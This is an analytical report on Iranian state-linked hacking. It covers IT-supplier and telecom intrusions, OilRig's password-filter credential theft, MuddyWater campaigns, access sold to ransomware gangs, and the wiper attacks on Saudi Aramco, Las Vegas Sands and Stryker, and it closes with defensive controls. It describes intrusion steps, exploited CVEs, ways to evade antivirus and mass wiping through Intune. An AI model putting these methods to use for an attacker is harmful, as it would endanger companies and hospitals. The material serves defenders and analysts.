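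Courts have faced the same problem. In 2025 the judge in the Ding case said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if another country had been involved, according to Eslinger's *Ex-Google Engineer Unlikely To Beat AI Trade Secrets Charges* (2025). In June 2026 an Iranian-born engineer, Mahdi Sadeghi, went on trial in Boston for conspiring to send electronic parts to Iran. His lawyer asked the jurors not to let the war influence them, according to Law360's *Engineer Plotted To Send US Tech To Iran, Jury Is Told*. In July, the Associated Press' *US citizen is found guilty of helping export tech to Iran* (2026) reported that they had found him guilty. The verdict does not show that prejudice played a part, and the charge concerned exports, not hacking or spying on an employer.

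Companies can limit insider theft without treating staff differently based on national origin. They can restrict sensitive designs to people who need them for current work, investigate unusual transfers by anyone, and block access from countries where nobody should be working. These rules would have applied equally to Khosravi, who opened such files in Iran, and to a California-born colleague who did the same.

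## Entry through telecoms and IT suppliers, and the sale of access

An IT contractor has the same kind of legitimate access as an employee, but often to dozens of companies. Iranian groups break into these contractors to reach their customers. They also pass access from one team to another, and at least one group has sold it to criminals.

### Why one supplier opens many networks

A company that looks after other firms' computers often stores their passwords, because its technicians need them to fix faults. It may also install remote monitoring and management (RMM) software on customers' machines, which lets technicians view files, run commands and install programs from elsewhere. Many customers also give the supplier an administrator account on their network that can create users and switch off security software. An intruder who takes over one technician's computer may gain all of this access,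 and the intruder's activity can look like routine maintenance.

Telecoms companies are worth spying on for their own sake because their records show who called whom and roughly where the phones were. Many also run networks for business and government customers. The Slovak security company ESET found a group it calls BladedFeline exploiting a telecoms provider in Uzbekistan while spying on Kurdish diplomats and Iraqi officials. ESET believes, with medium confidence, that BladedFeline is part of OilRig, a long-running espionage group that analysts commonly link to the intelligence ministry (MOIS). According to MITRE ATT&CK's *OilRig*, the group appears to exploit trust between organisations.

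Iranian attempts on IT service firms rose sharply in 2021. Microsoft's *Iranian targeting of IT sector on the rise* (2021) reports that by mid-November the company had sent more than 1,600 warnings to over 40 IT firms that year, compared with 48 in 2020. Microsoft warns customers whom hackers have only targeted as well as those they have compromised, so these figures are not counts of break-ins.

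Most of the increase was in India. Between mid-August and late September, Microsoft sent Indian organisations 1,788 warnings about Iranian groups, compared with only ten in the previous three years. About 80 per cent of them, or roughly 1,430, went to IT companies, which was nearly nine-tenths of the worldwide total for IT firms. Microsoft knew of no dispute between Iran and India that would explain the change, and inferred that the hackers wanted to reach the Indian firms' foreign clients.

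A break-in that July at an Israeli provider of business management software is better evidence of how the method works. Hackers whom Microsoft places in Iran copied passwords from the provider's network and compromised at least a dozen other organisations over the next two months. They entered a law firm's network through an account the provider managed, using a tool that runs commands on another computer. They also signed in to an email account that a defence company had set up for the provider. Microsoft judged that at least four of these break-ins used the provider's credentials or access, so the hackers may have reached the other organisations by different routes.

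### OilRig and the password filter

OilRig also attacks its targets directly. Trend Micro's *Earth Simnavaz (aka APT34) Levies Advanced Cyberattacks Against Middle East*, which uses the company's own name for OilRig, reconstructs a method that the group used in 2024:

1. **Entry.** The hackers uploaded a web shell to a vulnerable web server. A web shell is a small page that runs whatever commands its owner sends it, so the hackers could control the server through what looked like visits to a website.
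2. **Higher privileges.** They exploited a flaw in Windows, which Microsoft had patched that June, to gain full control of a machine. Their tool reused code that someone else had published.
3. **Movement.** They installed ngrok, a legitimate program that opens a tunnel through a firewall, and reached the domain controller, the server that checks logins for the whole network.
4. **Persistence.** They registered a malicious password filter. When a user chooses a new password, Windows shows it unencrypted to any registered filter, so that the filter can reject a weak one. The hackers' filter recorded it instead.
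5. **Collection.** Another program signed in to the victim's own email server with a stolen account and sent the passwords to the hackers as attachments. The subject line was "Update Service".

The usual response to a theft is to have everyone change their passwords. Because of the fourth step, the hackers get the new passwords too unless the victim finds the filter first. The fifth step makes the theft harder to notice, because a company's mail server routinely sends attachments to outsiders.

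Trend Micro expected the group to use the stolen accounts to phish further organisations. The previous year, OilRig had stayed inside a Middle Eastern government's network for eight months, from February to September 2023, according to Industrial Cyber's *Crambus cyber espionage group exploits PowerShell backdoor to target Middle Eastern government*, which reports research by Symantec, an American security company. The hackers stole files and passwords and installed a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access) that monitored incoming email for their commands and sent back the results.

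### MuddyWater's week in a Korean electronics company

MuddyWater, the espionage group under Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS), usually begins with a phishing email. According to ESET, an attached PDF links to a free file-sharing site that hosts the installer for a legitimate remote monitoring and management (RMM) program. Once the recipient installs the program, the hackers control the computer. Antivirus software may not flag the program, because many companies use such software.

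Symantec's *Seedworm*, named after the company's term for MuddyWater, describes the group's hack of a major South Korean electronics manufacturer in February 2026. Symantec could not establish how the hackers got in. The first sign of them was a burst of commands on 20 February. Within a minute, they had collected the computer's name, its user's privileges, the members of certain network groups and a list of the installed antivirus products. The speed and the way the commands started suggest that a script issued them. About 12 minutes later, the hackers took a screenshot, probably to see what the user was working on.

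Over the next few hours the hackers downloaded more tools and started two genuine programs, an audio utility and a component of SentinelOne's security software. They had put files beside these programs that made them load malicious code to steal passwords and cookies from web browsers, a method also used with the Microsoft program in the fake airline job offers. They also added an entry that launched the audio utility whenever the user logged in, so the malicious code would run again after a restart.

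They then tried several ways to get more powerful accounts. They copied the parts of Windows that store scrambled passwords, which they could try to crack on their own machines. One tool displayed the standard Windows login box and saved whatever the user typed. Symantec thinks the hackers used so many tools in case security software blocked one of them.

On 22 February the hackers took more screenshots, explored the network further and sent data out through sendit.sh, a public file-transfer site. For the next two days the malware mostly ran on a timer. After a pause of about 36 hours, they stole credentials again on 26 February and searched for a more privileged group of users, perhaps because they had not yet found a way into one. The last activity came on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, but the timing alone does not show that the war interrupted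 the operation.

Symantec did not identify the stolen files. It found the same campaign at at least nine organisations in nine countries, including government agencies, schools, manufacturers and an airport in the Middle East. It suggests that Iran wanted industrial secrets, intelligence on rival governments and, when the victim was a service company, access to its customers.

### The American bank, the airport and the software supplier

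According to Cybersecurity Dive, Symantec found that MuddyWater had also entered networks that month at a US bank, a US airport, non-profits in the United States and Canada, and the Israeli branch of an American software company that supplies the defence and aerospace industry. The hackers installed the first backdoor on 7 February and others from 14 February.

They used two new backdoors. Dindoor was on the networks of the bank, the software company and the Canadian organisation, and Fakeset was on those of the airport and the American non-profit. SecurityWeek reports that the hackers had signed Fakeset with two digital certificates, which are meant to identify a program's publisher. One, in the name "Donald Gay", had appeared in earlier MuddyWater attacks, which ties Fakeset to the group. The other, in the name "Amy Cherne", was also on Dindoor, which ties that backdoor to Fakeset and so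 to the group.

At the software company, the hackers tried to copy data to a commercial cloud storage service. Symantec did not immediately know whether they had succeeded. Brigid O Gorman, a Symantec analyst, said that being inside these networks before the war put the group in a "potentially dangerous position to launch attacks", but Symantec reported no destruction. SecurityWeek wrote in March that the activity had been disrupted.

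The software company is potentially the most valuable of these victims because of its customers. Iran could learn from its files which defence firms use its products and who administers those products. But there is no public evidence that the hackers reached any customer or altered any software. SentinelOne warns against calling the case a software supply-chain compromise without such evidence.

### A compromised supplier is not a poisoned update

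In a poisoned update, attackers add malicious code to a product before its maker distributes it, and customers then install it. Russian intelligence did this in 2020 to SolarWinds, an American maker of network software, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded the altered update. Hackers can also leave a supplier's products unchanged and use its passwords, accounts or remote tools to enter customers' networks one at a time, as Iranian hackers did through the Israeli provider in 2021.

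If attackers poison a supplier's software update, every customer who installed it has to assume it may have been breached. If they steal the supplier's credentials instead, the customers at risk are those whose networks the supplier can enter. Those customers can start by disabling the supplier's accounts and checking what the accounts did.

Hackers' misuse of a supplier's software inside a victim's network is easily confused with a hack of the supplier itself, as a 2026 campaign against Israeli government bodies and IT companies shows. Check Point Research's *Cavern Manticore*, published that July, describes hackers who installed malware through the update feature of SysAid, a program that IT departments use to manage their machines. They were already inside the victim's network and used the feature much as its own administrators would, to send a file to another machine. They did not hack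 SysAid itself or need a flaw in its software. Yet a Check Point Research news bulletin summarised the campaign as involving "a compromised software update mechanism", which a reader could easily take to mean that SysAid had sent its customers malware.

In several of the intrusions, Cavern Manticore gained initial access through remote monitoring and management (RMM) software that the victim already used. In some cases the hackers compromised one IT provider, moved from it to a second, and then reached their target. This requires them to know who supplies whom. It also means that a victim with a careful supplier can still be exposed through that supplier's own contractor.

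The malware's core program stayed on the machine and fetched others to browse files, query databases, guess passwords, map the network or open a tunnel. Newer versions deleted these additional programs at startup, which left investigators less to find. The core program contained 83 functions, 82 of which did nothing. An automated scanner that tested the wrong one would detect only harmless behaviour, and most of the samples received few or no warnings from the antivirus engines on VirusTotal.

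Some victims had blocked copying and file transfers in the remote desktop sessions that the hackers used, so the hackers sent documents to a printer at their own end of the connection. Restrictions on suppliers' sessions therefore have to cover printing too. A customer can also limit when a supplier's account works and on which machines, and require its own staff to approve each session.

Check Point Research found that Cavern Manticore had gained access to defence and government organisations during the American bombing campaign, but published no count of victims. Its evidence includes the overlaps with other MOIS-linked groups and a web domain registered through an Iranian hosting company. The domain supports a connection to Iran but is weak evidence of which agency was in charge.

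### Passing access to another team

Sometimes one team breaks in and another uses the access. For example, ESET tracked a MuddyWater campaign against 17 organisations in Israel and one in Egypt between September 2024 and March 2025. At an Israeli manufacturer, MuddyWater got in with a phishing email and a remote monitoring and management (RMM) program, then installed a second RMM program and stole passwords. Lyceum, a subgroup of OilRig, then probably used those passwords to take over the operation. Lyceum also broke into an Israeli utility that MuddyWater had compromised.

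ESET concluded that MuddyWater may act as an initial access broker, a team that breaks into networks for others. It judged that the joint operation was noisy and achieved little. Unit 42 noticed the same overlap between the groups and inferred that they shared resources. According to MITRE ATT&CK, other Iranian hackers receive or buy material from MuddyWater, including maps of its victims' networks. Both MuddyWater and OilRig have links to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS), so a transfer between them may simply be one ministry dividing up its work.

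Some tools appear to have been built to hand access from one team to another. Mandiant studied UNC1860, a group with apparent ties to MOIS that breaks into governments and telecoms companies in the Middle East. SecurityWeek describes two of the group's programs, TemplePlay and ViroGreen, whose graphical control panels let other teams connect to a victim's computer and operate the malware already there. With these panels, a second team can use the malware without learning how it works.

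Spies can also pass their access to a group that destroys data. In 2024 Check Point reported that Scarred Manticore, an espionage group it links to MOIS, appeared to hand over victims systematically to Void Manticore, the team behind the Handala persona. Scarred Manticore entered a network and read its email, sometimes for a long time, and Void Manticore later wiped the data. Check Point based this on the overlap in victims and the order in which the two groups appeared, in Israel and in the 2022 attack on Albania's government. This is good evidence of coordination, but it does not show who decided when to switch from spying to destruction.

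### Pioneer Kitten and the ransomware gangs

Pioneer Kitten, also called Fox Kitten and Lemon Sandstorm, has sold access outside the state. The group has attacked American organisations since 2017, including schools, local governments, banks and hospitals. In August 2024 the FBI and two other US agencies described its business in CISA's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024). (CISA is the American civilian cybersecurity agency.)

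The group looks for published flaws in equipment that connects an organisation to the internet, such as firewalls and the gateways staff use to log in from home. It finds vulnerable devices with Shodan, a search engine for machines reachable online.

| Equipment | Flaw | Use by Pioneer Kitten |
|---|---|---|
| Citrix NetScaler | CVE-2019-19781, CVE-2023-3519 | Break-ins |
| F5 BIG-IP | CVE-2022-1388 | Break-ins |
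| Pulse Secure/Ivanti gateways | CVE-2024-21887 | Break-ins |
| Palo Alto Networks firewalls | CVE-2024-3400 | Mass scanning from April 2024; break-ins |
| Check Point gateways | CVE-2024-24919 | Scanning for vulnerable devices in July 2024 |

The first number in each code is the year the flaw entered the public catalogue. The FBI judged that the group picks victims mainly by whether they own vulnerable equipment, so an organisation of no interest to Iranian intelligence can still become a target.

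Once inside a NetScaler gateway, the hackers recorded the passwords of people logging in and tried them on other systems. They created new accounts, including one named "John McCain" after the American senator. They also asked the victim's security staff or contractor to exempt their tools from blocking, as an employee might. Patching the flaw did not remove the hackers or cancel the passwords they had stolen, and they placed more web shells on the device immediately after its owners patched it.

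Pioneer Kitten at first offered this access on criminal marketplaces under the name Br0k3r, advertising full control of networks around the world. Later it worked directly with affiliates of three ransomware gangs, NoEscape, RansomHouse and ALPHV (also called BlackCat). An affiliate is a criminal who carries out attacks with a gang's software or brand and shares the proceeds. Pioneer Kitten gave the affiliates access, helped to lock the victims' systems and advised on how to extort them. In return it received a percentage of the ransom, but the agencies did not publish the percentage or the total earned.

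The hackers did not tell these partners that they were in Iran. One likely reason is that American sanctions make it legally risky for victims to pay anyone connected with the Iranian government, so a partner who knew might have refused the deal.

### Pay2Key.I2P

By 2025 hackers apparently linked to the same group were offering their own ransomware service, Pay2Key.I2P. Its name came from the 2020 Pay2Key attacks on Israeli companies and I2P, a network that hides where a website is hosted. In July 2025 the security company Morphisec linked the service to Pioneer Kitten and found that its ransomware was closely related to an existing type called Mimic.

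Pioneer Kitten had earlier opened networks for ransomware gangs in return for a share of the ransoms. Pay2Key.I2P reversed that role by supplying the software to affiliates, who carried out the attacks. Affiliates kept 70 per cent of each ransom, or 80 per cent if they attacked Iran's enemies. The operators claimed to have received more than 50 ransom payments, worth over $4 million, in four months, a claim that also served to attract new affiliates.

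### State policy, private income or cover?

The FBI believes that Pioneer Kitten works for the Iranian government, because the group also stole sensitive technical data in Israel and Azerbaijan and attacked American defence networks. Those targets would not normally interest a ransomware gang. But the FBI thinks the group's ransomware business is probably unauthorised, because members worried about the government monitoring their cryptocurrency. They would have less reason to worry if they were carrying out official orders.

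Private income is therefore the best explanation for the sales up to 2024. The hackers had the skills and tools, and could earn money by selling access to hacked networks that Iranian intelligence did not need. The Mabna Institute's hackers also made money on the side by selling professors' logins to students. The group that sold network access also used an Iranian company, Danesh Novin Sahand, which the FBI thinks was a cover for the group's hacking in general.

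It is less clear that the government tolerated the business. If the hackers were hiding it, their superiors may not have known at first. But they could hardly have missed it after August 2024, when the FBI published the company's name and registration number along with 14 of the group's bitcoin addresses. If Morphisec is right that Pioneer Kitten was behind Pay2Key.I2P, the group was running a more public ransomware business less than a year later, which suggests that the government at least tolerated it.

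The higher share for attacks on Iran's enemies could suggest that the state does more than tolerate the operators, since it gives Iran a cheap auxiliary force of criminals. But the operators could also be offering it to earn money while appearing loyal at home. Proof of state policy would require something like orders from an agency or payments to one, and no investigator has published either.

The idea that ransomware serves as cover for spying has the least support in Pioneer Kitten's case, because the FBI describes the group's ransomware work and its theft of secrets for the government as separate activities. Ransomware could provide cover if the group encrypted the same networks it had stolen secrets from, since the victim would then blame criminals and might not look for a spy. Using criminal partners still makes an Iranian intrusion harder to recognise, whether or not that is the intention.

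The American Hospital Association's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024) rejects the distinction, arguing that the initial access is state-sponsored, "sanctioned or not". The association, which represents likely victims, urges the US government to treat such attacks as threats to national security. A government that employs hackers and fails to control them does bear some blame for what they do with their skills. But the distinction matters for predicting attacks, because hackers acting on orders might stop if Tehran wanted to calm a crisis, while those selling access for their own profit would have little reason to.

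## Wiping company networks: Saudi Aramco, Las Vegas Sands and Stryker

Iranian hackers have also used their access to destroy data rather than hold it for ransom. American officials have tied Iran to such attacks on the oil producer Saudi Aramco in 2012, the casino operator Las Vegas Sands in 2014 and the medical technology maker Stryker in 2026.

### Saudi Aramco, August 2012

On the morning of 15 August 2012, the few people at work in Saudi Aramco's offices saw their screens flicker and their files disappear. Most of their colleagues were on holiday for Ramadan, and Unit 42 notes that the attack coincided with Lailat al Qadr, the holiest night of the Muslim year. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility and gave the company's support for the Saudi royal family as its reason.

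Iran had motives, because Stuxnet had damaged its centrifuges and someone had wiped its oil ministry's computers that April. American intelligence officials blamed Iran but offered no specific evidence, according to CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, an entry in a NATO-affiliated research centre's guide to cyber law. The leaked NSA memo of April 2013 is better evidence of Iran's role, because the NSA did not write it to persuade the public.

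It is still unclear how the hackers got in. Chris Kubecka, a consultant Aramco hired after the attack to secure its satellite offices, blamed a technician who clicked on a link in a scam email in mid-2012, according to CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015). Aramco did not respond when asked to confirm her account. A source familiar with the investigation told Reuters that someone with inside knowledge and privileges was responsible, according to Eurasia Review's *Saudi Arabia*. In December 2012 the Saudi interior ministry denied that any employee or contractor had taken part, according to AFP's *Oil giant says August cyber attack targeted all Saudi* (2012). The ministry kept the investigation's other results secret.

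The hackers used self-copying malware known as Shamoon. In Securelist's *Shamoon The Wiper*, researchers at Kaspersky explain how it destroyed the data on a computer:

1. Shamoon installed one program to communicate with the hackers and another to do the damage. The first reported to an address that only internal networks use, so the hackers had probably already taken over a machine inside the company.
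2. It waited for a date and time written into the code, which the hackers could change remotely.
3. It listed the files in folders for documents, downloads, pictures, video and music, then those on the desktop and some that Windows itself needs.
4. It overwrote these files with a fragment of a photograph of a burning American flag, repeated many times.
5. It overwrote the master boot record, the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts, and then blocks of data at regular intervals across the rest of the disk.
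6. It forced the computer to restart, which the computer could no longer do.

The fifth step saved time by writing to only part of the disk. On Kaspersky's 3-gigabyte test disk, Shamoon wrote 192 kilobytes every 16 megabytes, or just over 1 per cent of the space, so some files could survive, depending on their size and position.

Shamoon wrote directly to the disk using a legitimate driver (a small program that gives other software access to hardware) from the company EldoS. The hackers had only a trial licence for it, so the malware set each computer's clock back to a day in August 2012 when the trial was still valid. They also made mistakes, and Kaspersky called them "skillful amateurs". For example, a capital letter typed by mistake disabled the function that should have let them run further programs on infected machines.

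Kaspersky could not confirm at the time that Shamoon was the malware used at Aramco, but the date and time in the code exactly matched those the Cutting Sword of Justice had announced.

### Why the oil kept flowing

Aramco's technicians pulled cables out of servers around the world to stop the malware from spreading. The company said about 30,000 workstations were affected, according to Naharnet's *Saudi Oil Giant Fixes Network after Cyber Attack* (2012), while Kubecka put the number at 35,000. Oil production continued because drilling and pumping ran on separate, automated systems. CNNMoney saw company records that showed output steady at 9.5 million barrels a day.

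The head of Aramco's inquiry told reporters that the attackers had wanted to stop the flow of oil and gas. Shamoon was poorly suited to that, because nothing Kaspersky described in it could operate a pump or valve. But the attackers might have hoped that losing the office network would force the company to halt production.

Aramco and Kubecka disagree about the damage to the rest of the business. According to Tech Monitor (2012), Aramco had restored its main internal network by 27 August and maintained that the attack had not affected sales, distribution or finance. Kubecka said staff used typewriters and fax machines, and that the company turned away the tank trucks that supplied Saudi Arabia because it could not take payment. After 17 days, she said, it began giving the fuel out for free.

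Kubecka also said that Aramco flew representatives to factories in Southeast Asia to buy 50,000 hard drives, and that it took five months to bring a newly secured system back online. The two recovery times are compatible if the company was counting only its main network, but the accounts of sales are harder to reconcile. Aramco had a reason to reassure its customers, and Kubecka was about to give a conference talk on the attack. No total cost is public.

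Later versions of Shamoon hit at least 22 Saudi institutions between November 2016 and January 2017, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), though other reports give 15. Unit 42's *Shamoon 3 Targets Oil and Gas Organization* describes a further version that attacked an oil and gas organisation.

### Las Vegas Sands, February 2014

In October 2013 Sheldon Adelson, the chief executive and largest shareholder of Las Vegas Sands, said at Yeshiva University in New York that the United States should detonate a nuclear bomb in Iran as a warning. He also proposed threatening to wipe the country out if it continued its nuclear development. Two weeks later, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei responded that the American government "should slap these prating people in the mouth", according to The Jewish Press (2014).

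Most of what is known about the attack that followed comes from one Bloomberg Businessweek article, published ten months later and based partly on a report by the company's investigators. The hackers began probing the company's systems within a month or two of the speech. By January 2014 they were concentrating on its casino in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, a minor part of the business.

At Bethlehem, the hackers attacked the virtual private network (VPN), which lets employees reach their files from outside the office. Their software tried up to several thousand passwords a minute, in bursts that lasted an hour or more, according to the Businessweek text that No Agenda (2014) reposted. Summaries of the article differ on whether the attack worked. Nextgov's *Sands Casino Corporate Systems Eviscerated by Iranians* (2014) says the hackers broke into the VPN, but SC Magazine's *Sands Las Vegas hackers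 used wiper malware* says they entered through a flaw in a web development server, which is used to build and test web pages.

The hackers used a freely available tool to collect usernames and passwords from that server. One login belonged to a senior systems engineer who normally worked in Las Vegas and had visited Bethlehem. The Hacker News' *Las Vegas Sands' Casino Network hit by Destructive Malware* (2014) explains that this login gave the hackers access to the company's main network. They then wrote a small wiper and released it.

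The malware wiped thousands of servers, according to Reuters' *Las Vegas Sands' network hit by destructive malware in Feb* (2014). Email and most telephones stopped working. Guests at the company's Venetian hotel may have noticed little, because the slot machines, lifts and room keys still worked, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Why Iranian hackers targeted Sheldon Adelson's Sands*.

The hackers also replaced the casinos' web pages with images condemning Adelson and posted employees' personal details, including Social Security numbers. The sites stayed down for more than a week. The hackers stole customer data, including Social Security and driver's licence numbers, according to Business Insider's *That Time Iranian Hackers Paralyzed Billionaire Sheldon Adelson's Las Vegas Casino* (2014).

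The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian hackers launched massive cyber attack on Adelson's casino* cites Bloomberg's estimate of about $40 million in damage. In a regulatory filing a year after the attack, Sands wrote only that "certain company data may have been destroyed", according to the Hartford Business Journal.

The company's investigators, from Dell SecureWorks, blamed activist hackers who wanted to punish Adelson. But *Iran hacks America where it hurts* (Pauli, 2015) reported that James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee in February 2015 that Iran was behind the attack. In his written testimony, Clapper said only that "Iranian actors have been implicated", which could include hackers who acted without orders. emptywheel's *Why Didn't the Government Make a Bigger Deal about Iranians Hacking Sheldon* (2015), a post on a national security blog, pointed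 out that many news outlets had turned this phrase into a charge against Iran itself. Clapper published no evidence for either version, so the public case that the Iranian government ordered the attack rests mainly on his testimony and the choice of victim.

### When a chief executive speaks about Iran

The images on Sands's websites show that the hackers almost certainly chose the company because of what Adelson had said. A casino company has little intelligence value for Iran, and Sands ran none of the infrastructure that states usually try to disrupt. Any company whose leader speaks publicly about Iran could therefore become a target, even if its business has nothing to do with the country.

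No one can say how likely this is. Many executives and politicians have criticised Iran without any known attack on their organisations, and Adelson's proposal was extreme. Adelson was also Sands's largest shareholder, so damage to the company reduced his own wealth. A chief executive with few shares would lose less money, though hackers could still embarrass them by exposing data about staff or customers.

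The hackers wiped Las Vegas Sands' computers about four months after the speech, and their password guessing at Bethlehem had given the company some warning. A firm whose leader plans to speak about Iran can tell its security staff beforehand, so that they treat a burst of failed logins in the following months as a possible attack. They should also check small offices and recently bought businesses, since the hackers reached the Las Vegas network through the one in Pennsylvania.

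### Stryker, March 2026

Stryker discovered the attack on 11 March 2026. According to the Justice Department, Handala presented it as retaliation for "ongoing cyber assaults against the infrastructure of the Axis of Resistance" (Iran and its armed allies). That reason would apply to almost any large American company, so it does not explain why the attackers chose Stryker.

The hackers reportedly did the damage with Microsoft Intune, a service that lets a company's IT department manage its laptops and phones from one place. Each managed device regularly contacts Microsoft's cloud for instructions. If an employee loses a laptop, an administrator can send a command that erases its data and restores its factory settings. An intruder with the same powers can send that command to every managed device in the company. ThreatCluster's *FBI Seizes Iranian Hacktivist Group Websites After Stryker Cyberattack*,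 a summary of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, reports that the hackers gained access to an internal administrative account. How they got into the account is not public.

The table separates the company's statements from the government's and from everyone else's.

| Question | Stryker | US government | Handala and the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | Named no attacker | MOIS controlled the website that claimed the attack | Handala claimed it |
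| How? | Disruption of its "Microsoft environment"; later, a malicious file that could not spread | A "destructive malware attack" | Press: wipe commands sent through Intune |
| How many devices? | No figure | No figure in the Justice Department's announcement | Handala: more than 200,000; press: about 80,000, or "thousands" |
| Were hospitals affected? | Its products remained safe to use | The attack interfered with some emergency care in Maryland | Press: some British hospital orders affected |

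Stryker reported "no indication of ransomware or malware" in its *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with regulators on the day of the attack. The Justice Department's phrase may refer to the malicious file that Stryker found later, even if the attackers did the wiping through Intune. The government has not explicitly confirmed the method, but the FBI issued guidance to Intune users the day before it announced the seizure of Handala's websites, which suggests that it took the reports seriously.

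The number of devices wiped remains uncertain. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* reports as fact that the hackers wiped more than 200,000, but that figure comes from Handala. Teiss' *FBI seizes Handala hacktivist websites following destructive cyberattack on Stryker* and BleepingComputer's report both give about 80,000, while Cybersecurity Dive gives only "thousands". The 80,000 figure is more plausible than Handala's because it does not come from the attacker, but without a count from Stryker or the government, "thousands" is the safest description.

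### Effects on hospitals, orders and earnings

Stryker sent many employees home on the first day and told them not to connect to its systems, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026). The company briefly lost its electronic ordering system, and Britain's National Health Service set up an interim one for its orders.

The best evidence of harm to patients is the FBI's sworn affidavit, which The Record quotes. Some Maryland hospitals temporarily cut their connections to Stryker for fear the attack would reach them. With the company's systems disrupted, clinicians had to rely on radio consultation and verbal descriptions. The FBI concludes that the attack "in some cases interfered with the delivery of emergency medical care" in the state, but the quoted passages contain no report of an injury or death. The FBI blacked out the victim's name in the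 public version of the affidavit, but the date and details match the attack on Stryker.

Stryker told hospitals in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that its devices were safe and that the application they had asked about did not exchange data with the affected network. Some of the disruption therefore came from the hospitals' own precautions, not from Stryker's products. Those precautions were reasonable given how little anyone outside the company knew.

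Kevin Lobo, Stryker's chief executive, later told investors that customers had kept ordering but that the company "couldn't make product for almost three weeks", according to MarketBeat. In April Stryker told regulators that it had restored operations and that the attack had materially affected its first quarter.

Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for that quarter, has the most reliable figures. Sales rose by 2.6 per cent to $6.02 billion. MedTech Dive reports that they had grown by at least 10 per cent in every quarter of 2025. Adjusted earnings per share, which leave out acquisition costs and other unusual items, fell by 8.5 per cent to $2.60. Unadjusted profit rose, largely because acquisition costs had reduced it in early 2025.

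Higher manufacturing and supply costs lowered Stryker's gross margin by two percentage points, or about $120 million at that level of sales. The company attributed the higher costs primarily to production time lost in the attack. The $120 million is only a rough guide to the attack's cost, because it includes costs with other causes and leaves out the investigation and repairs.

First-quarter sales also fell about $317 million short of analysts' expectations, but Stryker seems to have delayed much of this revenue rather than lost it. It kept its forecast for the year, and StockStory's *Stryker (NYSE:SYK) Posts Q2 CY2026 Sales In Line With Estimates* (2026) reported that second-quarter sales grew by 9.4 per cent. Third-quarter net profit fell from a year earlier to $753 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Stryker Corp. Profit Declines In Q3* (2026), but no public evidence links the decline to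 the attack.

### From custom malware to stolen administrator power

| | Saudi Aramco, 2012 | Las Vegas Sands, 2014 | Stryker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely motive | Retaliation for sabotage | Adelson's remarks | Retaliation in wartime |
| Entry | Disputed: phishing or an insider | Small casino's VPN or web server | Not public |
| Spread | Self-copying malware | Engineer's stolen login, then malware | Intune already reached the devices |
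| Destruction | Custom wiper; 30,000–35,000 computers | Small custom wiper; thousands of servers | Built-in wipe command; number unconfirmed |
| What kept working | Oil production | Slot machines, lifts, room keys | Products already in hospitals |
| Recovery | 12 days for the main network; five months in Kubecka's account | More than a week for websites | About a month |
| Cost | Not public | About $40 million (press estimate) | No total published; adjusted earnings per share down 8.5% for the quarter |

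All three attacks required administrator access. Shamoon could not install its driver without it, and the hackers at Sands could not reach the Las Vegas network until they had the engineer's login. At Stryker, the hackers apparently did not have to write a wiper or copy it from machine to machine, because the company had already connected its devices to a service that could erase them.

Sending commands through a trusted service makes a large attack easier. The hackers do not need the programming skill that Shamoon's programmers partly lacked, and antivirus software would not normally block a genuine command from such a service. The command also reaches laptops in employees' homes, which a worm inside the office network might miss. Using legitimate tools is not entirely new, since Shamoon relied on a commercial driver to access the disk.

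A factory reset erases only the data on the device, not what the company stores elsewhere, and hackers can no longer order resets once the company regains control of the administrator account. Three cases over 14 years are too few to show that Iranian hackers have given up custom wipers.

### Controls that would have limited each attack

Aramco's most valuable protection was the existing separation between its production systems and its offices, which kept the oil flowing. Inside the office network, blocking connections between ordinary workstations would have slowed the malware's spread. Blocking unapproved drivers would have given limited protection because, as Kaspersky found, a program with administrator rights on Windows 7 could overwrite the boot record without the EldoS driver. Giving fewer accounts those rights would have been a better defence.

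At Sands, a limit on failed logins and a second factor on the VPN would have stopped the password guessing. The web development server was a separate weakness and needed to be isolated from systems that held real passwords. The most useful change would have been to give the visiting engineer a temporary account that worked only in Bethlehem, so that anyone who stole it could not have used it to enter the Las Vegas network.

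The most direct control for a company like Stryker is to require a second administrator to approve any wipe command. Limiting the number of devices that one account can erase in an hour would also give staff time to react. These rules work only if a stolen account cannot change them, so different people need to control the settings. Administrators can also log in with hardware keys and have full powers only during a task, which gives a thief fewer chances to use those powers.

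All three companies also needed a way to rebuild. Backups help only if the network's administrator accounts cannot delete them. A company preparing to lose email, telephones and laptops at once also needs clean spare machines and a printed list of people to call.

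## Data destruction disguised as ransomware in Israel

In Israel, some Iranian groups have destroyed data while pretending to hold it for ransom, a tactic security researchers call pseudo-ransomware. Other attackers there have encrypted data without offering to restore it, or have combined sabotage with what may have been real extortion. The hackers who wiped computers at Aramco, Sands and Stryker did not ask for money.

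### How ransomware differs from a disguised wiper

Genuine ransomware encrypts files with a secret key, then encrypts that key with a public key, so that only someone with the matching private key can recover the files. A victim who pays should receive the private key or a program that uses it. Criminal gangs design this scheme carefully because a serious mistake can cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Check Point Research's *Uncovering MosesStaff techniques* (2021).

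A disguised wiper may leave the same kind of ransom note as real ransomware, but paying cannot bring the files back, because the program has overwritten them or nobody kept the key. Investigators check whether the attackers hold a working key, whether victims who pay get their data back, and whether anyone negotiates. Failing one of these tests proves little, since criminals also write faulty programs and break off talks. A state may still be responsible when an attack passes all three, because government hackers can use ransomware that works.

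### Agrius and the wiper that became ransomware

Agrius began spying in Israel in 2020 and soon turned to destroying data. *From Wiper to Ransomware* (Ben Shushan Ehrlich, 2021), a study for SentinelOne's research team, linked the group to Iran with medium confidence. Check Point Research mentions later reports that tie it to the intelligence ministry (MOIS), but considers the group's affiliation within Iran unclear.

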